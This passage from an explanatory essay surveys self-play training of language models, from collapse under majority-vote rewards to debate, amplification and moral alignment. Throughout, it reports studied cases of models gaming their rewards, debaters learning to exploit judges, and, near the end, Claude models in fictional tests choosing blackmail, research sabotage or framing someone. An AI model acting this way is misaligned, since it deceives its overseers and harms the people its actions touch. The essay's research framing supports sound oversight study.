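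Fang and colleagues saw an extreme case when they removed their usual filter, which discards questions on which the model's answers agree too little or too much. The model's reward kept rising, but its accuracy fell sharply after about 100 training steps, and its MATH-500 score dropped to 11.6%. It often reasoned correctly and then gave 0 as its final answer. Because every attempt gave the same answer, each one matched the majority and was rewarded. This is an example of *collapse*, in which self-play makes a model worse instead of better, often while the score it gives itself still rises.

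R-Zero kept its filter and collapsed more slowly. Using GPT-4o's answers as a key, Huang and colleagues found that the majority vote became less reliable as the questions got harder. It was right on 79% of questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Scores fell after the third round. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds, and its math average dropped from 49.1 to 42.9, almost where it had started.

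The problem was worse when one model played both roles. In a separate check, the majority answer was correct on 63.4% of first-round questions when the roles shared a model and 71.0% when they used separate models. The shared model's scores also began to fall after the first round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

Wrong answer keys can't fully explain collapse. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline while 70.6% of its majority answers were still right, but one with 4 billion parameters kept improving until only 48.8% were right.

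### Which tasks the solver trains on

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated the choice of which tasks enter the training set from how the solver's answers earn rewards, a distinction earlier studies had tended not to make. The proposer wrote short Python programs, and the solver predicted their output. A strict admission check, like the one in Absolute Zero, accepted a program only if it gave the same output twice. Without the check, any task in a readable format entered the training set.

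The solver's reward depended on either the program's real output or agreement, meaning the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The proposer's reward was higher when the solver failed, and it used either the real output or the output the proposer had given.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operations, in which every valid program produces exactly one whole number. Before training, test accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the small language. The table shows test accuracy after training.

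| Admission check | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Real output | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| Yes | Real output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| Yes | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| No | Real output | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| No | Proposer's claim | Real output | 0.6% | 58% |
| No | Real output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
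| No | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

Training with the check was stable under every reward, even when neither role's reward used the real output. Every Python run collapsed without it. Solvers rewarded for agreement settled on answers they could repeat across all their attempts, and within about 200 steps they earned nearly the full reward while getting almost nothing right.

Solvers rewarded for matching the real output failed for a different reason. The proposer began to write programs whose output depended on chance or on how Python displays decimals, so the solvers no longer had a clear right answer to learn. This could not happen in the small language, where these solvers stayed near their starting accuracy. The finding that no reward is enough alone therefore applies to settings like Python, where a task can be ambiguous.

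Pu and colleagues also describe a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". In the unchecked Python runs, a solver rewarded for agreement rather than correctness collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used the real output. They explain that such a proposer concentrates on clean, well-formed programs, where the solver's attempts can most easily agree whether or not the shared answer is right.

The paradox concerns only the speed of collapse, since both Python runs ended near zero. The paradox may also not be general, because in the small language the solver paired with the better-informed proposer finished higher, at 38% against 18%.

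The researchers then let in a fixed share of the tasks that failed the check, using agreement as the solver's reward. At 5%, the solver's reward began to diverge from its accuracy on the training tasks, but its test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at a 20% share, but only 0.4% at 40%. The collapse didn't show in a broader average over several kinds of test, which still looked healthy at 40%.

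Another run kept the check strict for 150 steps and then let in 5% of failed tasks. Accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% when the check stayed strict. Letting in failed tasks late did more harm than letting in the same share from the start, which is odd and may mean that results vary considerably between runs.

The check never graded answers, but it needed Python to confirm that each task had one. Essay questions and requests for advice have no comparable test, so although the study explains how agreement can be a safe reward in programming, its remedy doesn't carry over directly to open-ended tasks.

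### Tasks that only look varied

Even valid tasks stop being useful if the model learns the same thing from all of them. In Pu and colleagues' experiments with strict admission, learning eventually stalled, and fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were still entering the training set.

R-Zero penalizes questions that share too many words with others in the same batch. Li and colleagues found that a proposer can avoid this penalty without producing real variety, either by returning to questions from earlier rounds, which the penalty doesn't cover, or by rewording the same problem.

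Suppose a farm has chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs in total, and we want to know how many are rabbits. If there are x chickens and y rabbits, then x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94, so y = 12. A question about 35 motorcycles and cars with 94 wheels shares few words with this one but leads to the same equations. Another example is to find the smallest n such that n, n + 1 and n + 2 are divisible by 3, 4 and 5, respectively. The proposer wrote more versions with 5, 7 and 11, and with 3, 5 and 7.

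Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether new questions essentially repeated earlier ones. For R-Zero, the share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% over the rounds, even as the penalty for repeated wording fell. These figures are probably too high, because GPT-4o had instructions to answer "duplicate" when in doubt, but that doesn't explain the rise.

To reduce repeated questions, Li and colleagues have another model translate each question into a short Python program with neutral names such as x and y. They then compare these programs, rather than the questions' wording, with each other and with programs from earlier rounds. The share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%, and the math average rose in each of five rounds, reaching 52.6. The method works for math because a program can express the solution, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work in fields that are hard to formalize.

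*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) instead shows the proposer a few human examples and mixes human problems into the solver's training. This brings in new material from outside.

Models can narrow in this way even without any training. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that when two copies of the model talked to each other with few instructions, they soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence in 90 to 100% of conversations. Many of these conversations went on to spiritual themes and mutual gratitude. Nothing rewarded these topics. Each copy was responding to text much like its own, with no user to change the subject.

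### Scoring open-ended writing

Voting doesn't work for essays, because no two would match. Some researchers have models debate before a judge, while others have a model score each answer. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) combined the model's own score with one from a separate *reward model*, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote instructions as the proposer and followed them as the solver. The solver was trained to raise the reward model's score, and the proposer was trained to lower it.

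In some runs, this game degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not that was helpful. Kuba and colleagues therefore had the original version of Llama award each exchange one point for each of seven criteria it met, including whether the instruction was clear and whether the user would probably like the answer's style. Both players received these points on top of their other rewards, so the proposer was also rewarded for writing sensible instructions.

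For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions that an OpenAI model had generated from a small number of human-written examples. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's.

| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Alpaca | 40.9% |
| Self-play without the self-given score | 40.1% |
| Self-play with the self-given score | 40.6% |
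| Alpaca, then self-play without the self-given score | 40.0% |
| Alpaca, then self-play with the self-given score | 43.1% |

Many comparisons were ties, so the original model would win about a third of the time against itself. Against that baseline, self-play did about as well as training on Alpaca. The score the model gave itself made little difference at first but helped when self-play followed other training. A later version of the paper also reports improvements in math and coding. The outside reward model was used throughout, so these results don't show that a model can be its only judge. Kuba and colleagues say the reward model's judgment limits how good the solver can become.

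As a comparison for SeRL, Fang and colleagues tested a method closer to pure self-judgment, in which models scored their own math answers against written criteria and trained on the resulting preferences. Llama's MATH-500 score fell from 47.6% to 42.4%, then to 38.3% and 32.7%. The larger Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct fell much less, from 74.2% to 71.6%, and it scored its own answers more accurately.

If a fixed judge limits the solver, one response is to train the judge as well. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of answers, assuming in advance which answer is better instead of using the judge's own scores. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer counts as better than the proposer's answer to the same task, because only the solver trains to answer well. In the other, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks counts as better than one the solver wrote in a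 single attempt.

Over ten rounds in which the judge was also trained, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on three tests of open-ended writing rose from 9.6 to 20.8. With a frozen judge, the score stopped rising after about three rounds and reached 16.4. About 60% of the gain was therefore possible without training the judge, but training it allowed the model to keep improving.

Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 whether it agreed with their assumed order. For the first kind of pair, it agreed 88% of the time in the first round and about 66% later. For the second kind, it agreed only 21% of the time in the first round and more than half the time from the fourth round on. By Claude's judgment, many of the early pairs trained the judge on the wrong order. The judge also started as an existing reward model, so "zero data" again leaves out earlier human input. Other models marked the writing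 tests, so the solver may have learned partly to write what models score highly.

Broader research on self-improvement suggests that models are poor judges of their own work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that self-improvement has been strongest with formal verifiers and weakest where models assess themselves. It also cites an earlier finding that, without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and can make their answers worse by trying.

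### Telling its own text from human text

A model can also train on open-ended answers without judging their quality. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced a method called SPIN, which starts with prompts and human answers. The current model writes its own answer to each prompt. Its next version then trains to tell the two apart by giving the human answer a higher score. If d is the human answer's score minus the model's, the loss is

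log(1 + e^(−d)).

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the human answer scores 2 higher. The score measures how much more probable the new version makes an answer than the previous version did, so learning to tell the answers apart also makes the model write more like the human examples. The new version then becomes the opponent.

SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on a set of standard tests from 58.1 to 63.2, while further ordinary training on the same data brought no improvement or made it worse. But Chen and colleagues proved that the process reaches its optimum only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones and so can't be told apart from them. SPIN is therefore a form of imitation learning, and they acknowledge that the human data limits how good the model can get. In their experiment, the model was actually imitating ChatGPT,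 which had generated the conversations in the dataset.

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) reports another problem with SPIN. The target answers scored higher than the model's own but remained less probable. Suppose the probability of a target answer doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, while the probability of the model's own answer halves from 0.1 to 0.05. The target scores higher, but the model is still 25 times as likely to give its own answer. The paper's revised method corrects this, but it still trains on 50,000 example answers.

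### Rewards measured in the world

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton argue that programs should learn from rewards based on the measured effects of their actions, rather than on the model's opinion or a human example. They call these *grounded rewards*. A health assistant's reward might combine its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and a language tutor's might depend on exam results. People can supply some of the measurements. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. A program trained this way could discover a method that experts would have rejected, as TD-Gammon did in backgammon.

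Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn from experience. Kuba and colleagues similarly hope that self-play could add to human knowledge once AI systems can gather their own data from the physical world.

One objection is that a program can raise a measurement without achieving what the measurement stands for. A health assistant rewarded for its user's step count would score well if the user shook the phone, and a tutor rewarded for exam results might teach tricks for passing exams. Wiener's "nominal victory on points" is the same problem, except that the rules of a war game determine the score instead of a sensor.

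Silver and Sutton reply that the reward need not stay fixed. They suggest a network that chooses and combines measurements according to the user's goal, and adjusts the combination when the user is dissatisfied. For example, if the user's step count rises but they feel no fitter, steps should count for less. They compare this to how people change a target they have set for others when they notice someone gaming it. A little human feedback could then guide a lot of learning from measurements. They concede that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

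Their reply works best when the harm is visible, appears soon and can be undone. Wiener worried that people might notice it too late. A program can also game user satisfaction, for instance through flattery. And because people decide when the reward is wrong, the program is still limited by their judgment of whether an outcome is good, though not by their ideas about how to reach it.

Measurements from the world are also slow. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in a few days, but finding out whether a new routine improves someone's sleep takes weeks. Silver and Sutton suggest that programs could learn a model of the world and use it to predict the effects of their actions, much as MuZero did for games. The program would then often rely on its own predictions again, but unlike a majority vote, those predictions would eventually be tested against real results.

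## Self-play on moral questions

A program that copies people's moral behavior also copies their faults, a difficulty Brian Christian raises at the end of the chapter on imitation in *The Alignment Problem* (2020). Imitation therefore limits how good the program can become, as it does for a program that copies Go players. AlphaGo Zero could surpass human players because the rules of Go determined when it had won. Ethics has no outside measure of that kind, so it is unclear how a self-taught program could become morally better than people, or how anyone would know that it had.

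Christian gave a practical example in a podcast interview, *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). A company that wants to hire a more diverse group of engineers than it did in the 1990s should not train a résumé screener on its decisions from that decade, because the screener will repeat them. Trial and error with a reward would avoid this, but someone has to supply the reward. *This new book explores the difficulty of aligning AI with our values*, a review, quotes Christian's remark that life "emphatically does not come pre-labeled" with feedback on each action, and that the authorities who correct us often disagree.

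People can sometimes recognize good behavior that they can't produce. Christian describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices. For each choice, a person watched two short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. Most people also think some of their own conduct is wrong, so a program that learned from their judgments might behave better than one that copied their actions. But Christian doubts that the method extends easily to large moral questions. He imagines asking someone to compare two front pages of the *New York Times* from 2030 and say which shows the happier world.

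### What a plain score produces

The simplest way to apply self-play to moral behavior is to give each player points and let it maximize them. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows one player's points.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Suppose a program plays a single round against a copy that cooperates with probability p. Cooperating earns 3p points on average, and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, which is 1 + p more. Since defecting earns more whatever p is, training makes both copies defect more often until each earns 1 point, instead of the 3 each would earn if both cooperated.

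This outcome depends on a detail of the training. Ordinary self-play treats the copy's policy as fixed while it adjusts the learner. A designer could instead score each policy by how well it does against an exact copy that changes along with it. If both copies cooperate with probability p, each then averages

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²,

which keeps rising until p = 1. Training would now produce full cooperation, although a stranger could exploit the resulting program by defecting. The designer decides which kind of training to use, and the points themselves don't favor either.

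Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind studied richer versions of such dilemmas in 2017. In their game Gathering, two programs earned points by collecting apples and could temporarily remove each other with a beam. Firing the beam earned nothing directly but left more apples for the player who fired it. The programs mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful and became more aggressive when apples were scarce. In another game, Wolfpack, two programs hunted prey and earned more if both were close by at the capture, and they learned to hunt together. Larger networks became more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. The players were separate learners rather than copies of one program, but the result fits the calculation above, since greater ability made them better at whatever the researchers' choice of scoring favored.

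In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi built moral principles into the reward for a small language model trained on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One reward, which they called utilitarian, was the sum of both players' points. With the payoffs above, cooperating scores 6 rather than 5 if the partner cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 if the partner defects, so the model should always cooperate. Another, called deontological (based on duties), penalized the model for defecting against a partner who had cooperated on the previous move. The moral rewards could make the model unlearn a selfish policy, and some of what it learned carried over to other simple games.

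The two rewards differ when a partner always defects. A model scores higher under the utilitarian reward if it cooperates anyway, while under the deontological one it can retaliate without penalty. Tennant and colleagues took both rewards from existing moral traditions. Their training can show how well a model follows either one but not which is right, and training a model on one gives it no incentive to discover the other.

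### Amplification: a person in place of the search

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a different use of self-play in a 2017 blog post, "AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification". Instead of learning from a search, as AlphaGo Zero's network does, the model learns from a person who can consult copies of it. One round works like this:

1. The person receives a question, such as whether a city should ban wood-burning stoves.
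2. The person splits it into smaller questions and gives each to a copy of the model. One copy estimates how many illnesses the ban would prevent, and another how many households have no other heating.
3. The person combines the answers into a decision.
4. Training adjusts the model so that it gives this decision directly, without the intermediate steps.

In the next round, each copy can do alone what previously took a person and several copies, so the person can ask the copies harder questions. Researchers call this process *iterated distillation and amplification*. The person amplifies what they can do by consulting the copies, and training distills the result into the model.

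Self-play is attractive for moral questions because the person's own judgment guides every step. A person with a thousand patient assistants might notice consequences and inconsistencies that they would miss in an afternoon of thinking alone. The model would then learn this more careful judgment.

Amplification has a counterpart to AlphaGo Zero's search but none to the finished games that correct AlphaGo Zero's value function. If the person gives too little weight to cold households, the model learns to do the same, and the next round starts from that model. Suppose each round has a 1% chance of introducing a mistaken value that all later rounds copy. The chance of at least one such mistake after 50 rounds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The person can still notice and reverse a mistake, but only by using a standard that the earlier rounds have not changed.

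### Debate: self-play before a human judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a game in which two copies of a model give different answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the copy that gave the more truthful and useful information as the winner. Because one copy wins and the other loses, the game is zero-sum, and ordinary self-play can train both sides.

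Debate could help a judge with questions that are too large to check directly. Suppose one debater states the sum of 1,024 numbers and the other says it is wrong. The first must then state the sum of each half. If the total is wrong, at least one of these sums is wrong too, and the opponent points to it. The first debater then splits that half, and so on. After ten splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge can settle the dispute by looking it up.

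Irving, Christiano and Amodei expressed this in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who reads a single argument can settle questions in the class NP, those whose correct answers have a short proof. If two perfect debaters argue before the same judge, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class researchers believe is much larger. PSPACE includes problems like working out who can force a win in certain board games.

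The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge decides the final small point correctly. In real debates, the proposal also relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie. A debater can undermine this with an *obfuscated argument*, a long chain of plausible steps with an error that neither side can find. An honest opponent may know that the conclusion of a 100-step argument is false but be unable to tell the judge which step is wrong.

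Recent theory deals with part of this problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a protocol with guarantees for "sufficiently stable" problems, roughly those whose answers don't depend on small errors in the underlying judgments. It also proves that no protocol can do better without further assumptions about the human judgments. Many moral dilemmas are probably not stable. If someone is torn between keeping a promise and helping a stranger, a slight change in the weight of either reverses the answer.

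### How well judges do

The largest recent test with people covers questions of fact. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words each. Every judge chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterward. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, which argued for whichever statement it had been assigned.

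| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| People, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72% | 48% |

Debate helped human judges, but the 16-point rise probably overstates how much. The judges who saw debates happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, while those with a single adviser started at 51%. The final scores, 58% with debate and 49% with a single adviser, are a fairer comparison. The language models' results were mixed, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant.

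Carro and colleagues also instructed some language models to hold a true or false general belief about the topic. Debate reinforced Claude Sonnet 4's starting belief in both cases, raising its accuracy from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and lowering it from 13% to 8% when the belief was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy rose from 4% to 20% when it started with a false belief.

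Other researchers have used debate to train models, not just to inform judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player proposes a solution, another criticizes it, the first replies, and a language model gives the verdict. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task better. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper provided the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with standard training on a language model's scores. But they also mention a 2026 experiment on mathematical reasoning in which debate training improved accuracy while the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

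*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most positive results for debate come from experiments in which the debaters can see material that the judge can't, such as the story that a question is about. It proposes a procedure based on mediation instead. Carro and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, also conclude that without such hidden material, debate does not consistently beat a judge who answers alone. They cite a finding that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

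The original 2018 experiment also hid information from the judge. Two programs argued about which digit an image showed by revealing pixels to the judge, which could see only six of them. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Whether these results carry over to moral questions

Moral disputes often include questions of fact. People who disagree about the stove ban may disagree about how many illnesses smoke causes, and debate could settle that question as well as it settles one about aircraft. Debate could also expose an argument that contradicts itself. The evidence applies reasonably well to these parts of a dispute.

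Debate carries over much less well to the moral questions that remain. A debate about the sum of 1,024 numbers ends at an entry that the judge can look up. A moral debate may end at whether cleaner air for everyone justifies hardship for a few, and the judge has only an opinion on that. The finding that debaters must know more than the judge is another difficulty. Researchers can check who knows more about supersonic aircraft because they have the answers, but they have no agreed way to check who knows more about right and wrong.

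*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) is one of the few studies to use subjective questions. It measured the models' beliefs before the debates and found that debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe. This helps on factual questions if the models' beliefs are usually correct. On a moral question, debate may favor whatever opinion the model absorbed from its training text. Two copies of one model share that opinion, so self-play would then produce a well-argued version of a common human view.

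Without an answer key, it is also impossible to calculate how strongly a judge's verdict supports a claim. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. If judges accept 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones, their acceptance raises the probability that the claim is true to 60/(60 + 40), or 60%. If they accept 55% of false ones, the probability rises only to 60/(60 + 55), or about 52%. Carro and colleagues could measure these rates because they knew which statements were true. For moral claims, nobody can measure either rate without first deciding which claims are true.

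### What would count as moral improvement

Philosophers disagree about what makes one moral view better than another. If a self-taught program concluded that a farmed chicken's pain matters as much as similar pain in a person, they would test that conclusion in different ways.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so for them the program has improved if its conclusion is closer to the truth. Realism makes it easy to understand how a program could surpass its human teachers, because everyone alive could be wrong about chickens. But it doesn't explain how to check whether the program has done so. Agreement between people who reasoned separately would be some evidence, as it is in science, but agreement between copies of one model would be much weaker evidence.

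Evolution makes the realist's problem harder, because natural selection favored moral beliefs that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that this line of thought raises basic challenges even to stating what it means to align a machine with the right values. If this line of thought is correct, human judges may share errors that no debate before them would remove. A realist can reply that evolution did not select for true beliefs about prime numbers either, yet people learned to reason about them correctly. But mathematicians have proofs, which settle disputes far more reliably than moral arguments do.

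John Rawls proposed a way to test moral beliefs without independent access to moral facts. In his method, *reflective equilibrium*, a person adjusts general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Someone may believe that causing pain for a small benefit is wrong, that chickens feel pain, and that eating cheap chicken is fine. A program that points out this conflict has helped, but the person can resolve it either by giving up cheap chicken or by limiting the principle to human pain. Both changes make the beliefs coherent, so coherence alone can't determine which is an improvement, and a skilled debater could steer the person toward either.

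Other philosophers ask what people would value if they were better informed and thought more clearly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more and were closer to the people they wished to be. An example from Christian's interview shows why actual behavior is a poor guide to this. An app detected that a person with an alcohol addiction lingered over pictures of drinks, and it showed more of them. The same person might pour away every bottle in the house to avoid temptation. By the idealized standard, the app should have learned from that choice instead.

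An idealized standard allows a program to go beyond what people now believe while still being judged by their values. But nobody can consult the idealized person. A program has to predict what that person would say, and its prediction may depend on which facts it presents first or what it counts as clear thinking. Different people, once idealized, may also reach different conclusions. An UnHerd review of Christian's book objects that we have no single, unanimous set of human values to give a machine. Dale and Saad suggest a parliamentary approach, in which several moral views share influence over decisions. This avoids relying on one theory, but someone still has to decide which views to include.

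### Telling a discovery from a persuasive error

Move 37 surprised Go experts, but the game continued and AlphaGo won. A surprising moral conclusion cannot be tested this way. People can adopt it and observe the consequences, but they have to judge those consequences by the moral standards that the conclusion would change.

Christiano has described a related choice in physics, in which an AI proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with an argument that no one can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and permanently give up on everything they don't understand. If they build the accelerator, they will at least learn whether it works. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that people would find it hard even to give sensible instructions to an AI far more intelligent than they are. If so, they would probably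 also find it hard to judge its moral arguments.

Some checks would still provide evidence. The simplest is to have the program argue for the opposite conclusion with equal effort. If it persuades just as many people, its success with the original conclusion is weak evidence that the conclusion is right. Another check is whether people who began with opposite views move toward the same conclusion, and whether they still hold it months later, after hearing good critics. A conclusion that rests on checkable facts, such as evidence that an animal feels pain, deserves more trust than one that depends on a clever redefinition.

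Researchers could also test self-play on an old dispute, by training a model only on texts from before the abolition of slavery and seeing whether self-play leads it to condemn slavery. Success would be impressive, since many educated people at the time did not condemn it. But abolitionists were already writing then, so the model might only have selected the best view in its training texts. The researchers would also be judging its answers by present-day morality, which may contain errors that will be just as obvious to later generations. The test could therefore show that a method falls short of present-day morality, but not that it goes beyond it.

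### Winning over the judge, drift and private norms

A program that trains for a judge's approval may learn what persuades the judge. This danger is the best documented, since debaters have already learned to exploit language-model judges in training. Human judges have predictable biases too, and Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that consistent errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. Training compounds these errors because it makes a misleading argument that works once more likely to be used again, just as it does with a winning move in Go.

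Using more judges helps only if they differ. Carro and colleagues had panels of language models discuss a debate and then decide again. When all seven judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, so discussion corrected more errors than it caused. Panels of three showed a similar reversal, but it was not statistically significant.

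These results are also relevant to whether self-play could reinforce a drift in a model's values. The copies that propose a moral view and the copies that assess it may share the same mistake, and their agreement then looks like support for the view. When language models collapsed after training on their own majority answers, researchers could detect the collapse by comparing the answers with a key. A model whose moral views drifted in the same way would still be consistent and confident, and if it had also shaped its human judges' opinions, they might see the change as progress. This evidence is indirect because the experiments used mathematics, programming and facts about technology.

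The possibility that self-play would produce private moral norms is more speculative. Hanabi programs invented conventions that worked between copies but failed with unfamiliar partners, and moral rules are partly conventions too. Copies that bargain with each other might come to treat a promise as binding only if both sides repeat it. They would then break many promises that people consider binding while still following their own rule. Testing the program with unfamiliar partners, including people, would reveal such a norm if it affected cooperation with them. A norm that the copies used only among themselves would be harder to notice.

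### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic has tried a method that keeps human principles at the center of training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where an AI could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests.

They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

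Training on about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of examples from quite different situations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like examples. In the smaller set, a user faced a moral dilemma and the model gave advice that followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The model trained on this advice also did better in a broader audit of its behavior, whereas training on test-like examples had not improved results in such audits. Training on reasons and principles seems to have carried over to new situations better than training on examples of correct behavior.

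Kutasov and colleagues produced the advice by a method that resembles amplification. Claude wrote a first answer, then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote its answer to fit. They then trained the model to give the revised answer directly. Without the rewriting step, the rate of misbehavior was 19% instead of 1%. A model can therefore learn from its own more careful work on a moral question, at least when it can check that work against a human text.

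In this method, a constitution written by people takes the referee's place. The tests also count acts that almost everyone condemns, such as blackmail, as failures. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to follow human principles more reliably than it follows examples, and perhaps more reliably than many people follow them. It was not designed to test whether the model could improve the principles. If the constitution contained a moral mistake, the rewriting step would bring the answers closer to that mistake, and the training that spreads good principles to new situations would probably spread the mistake too.
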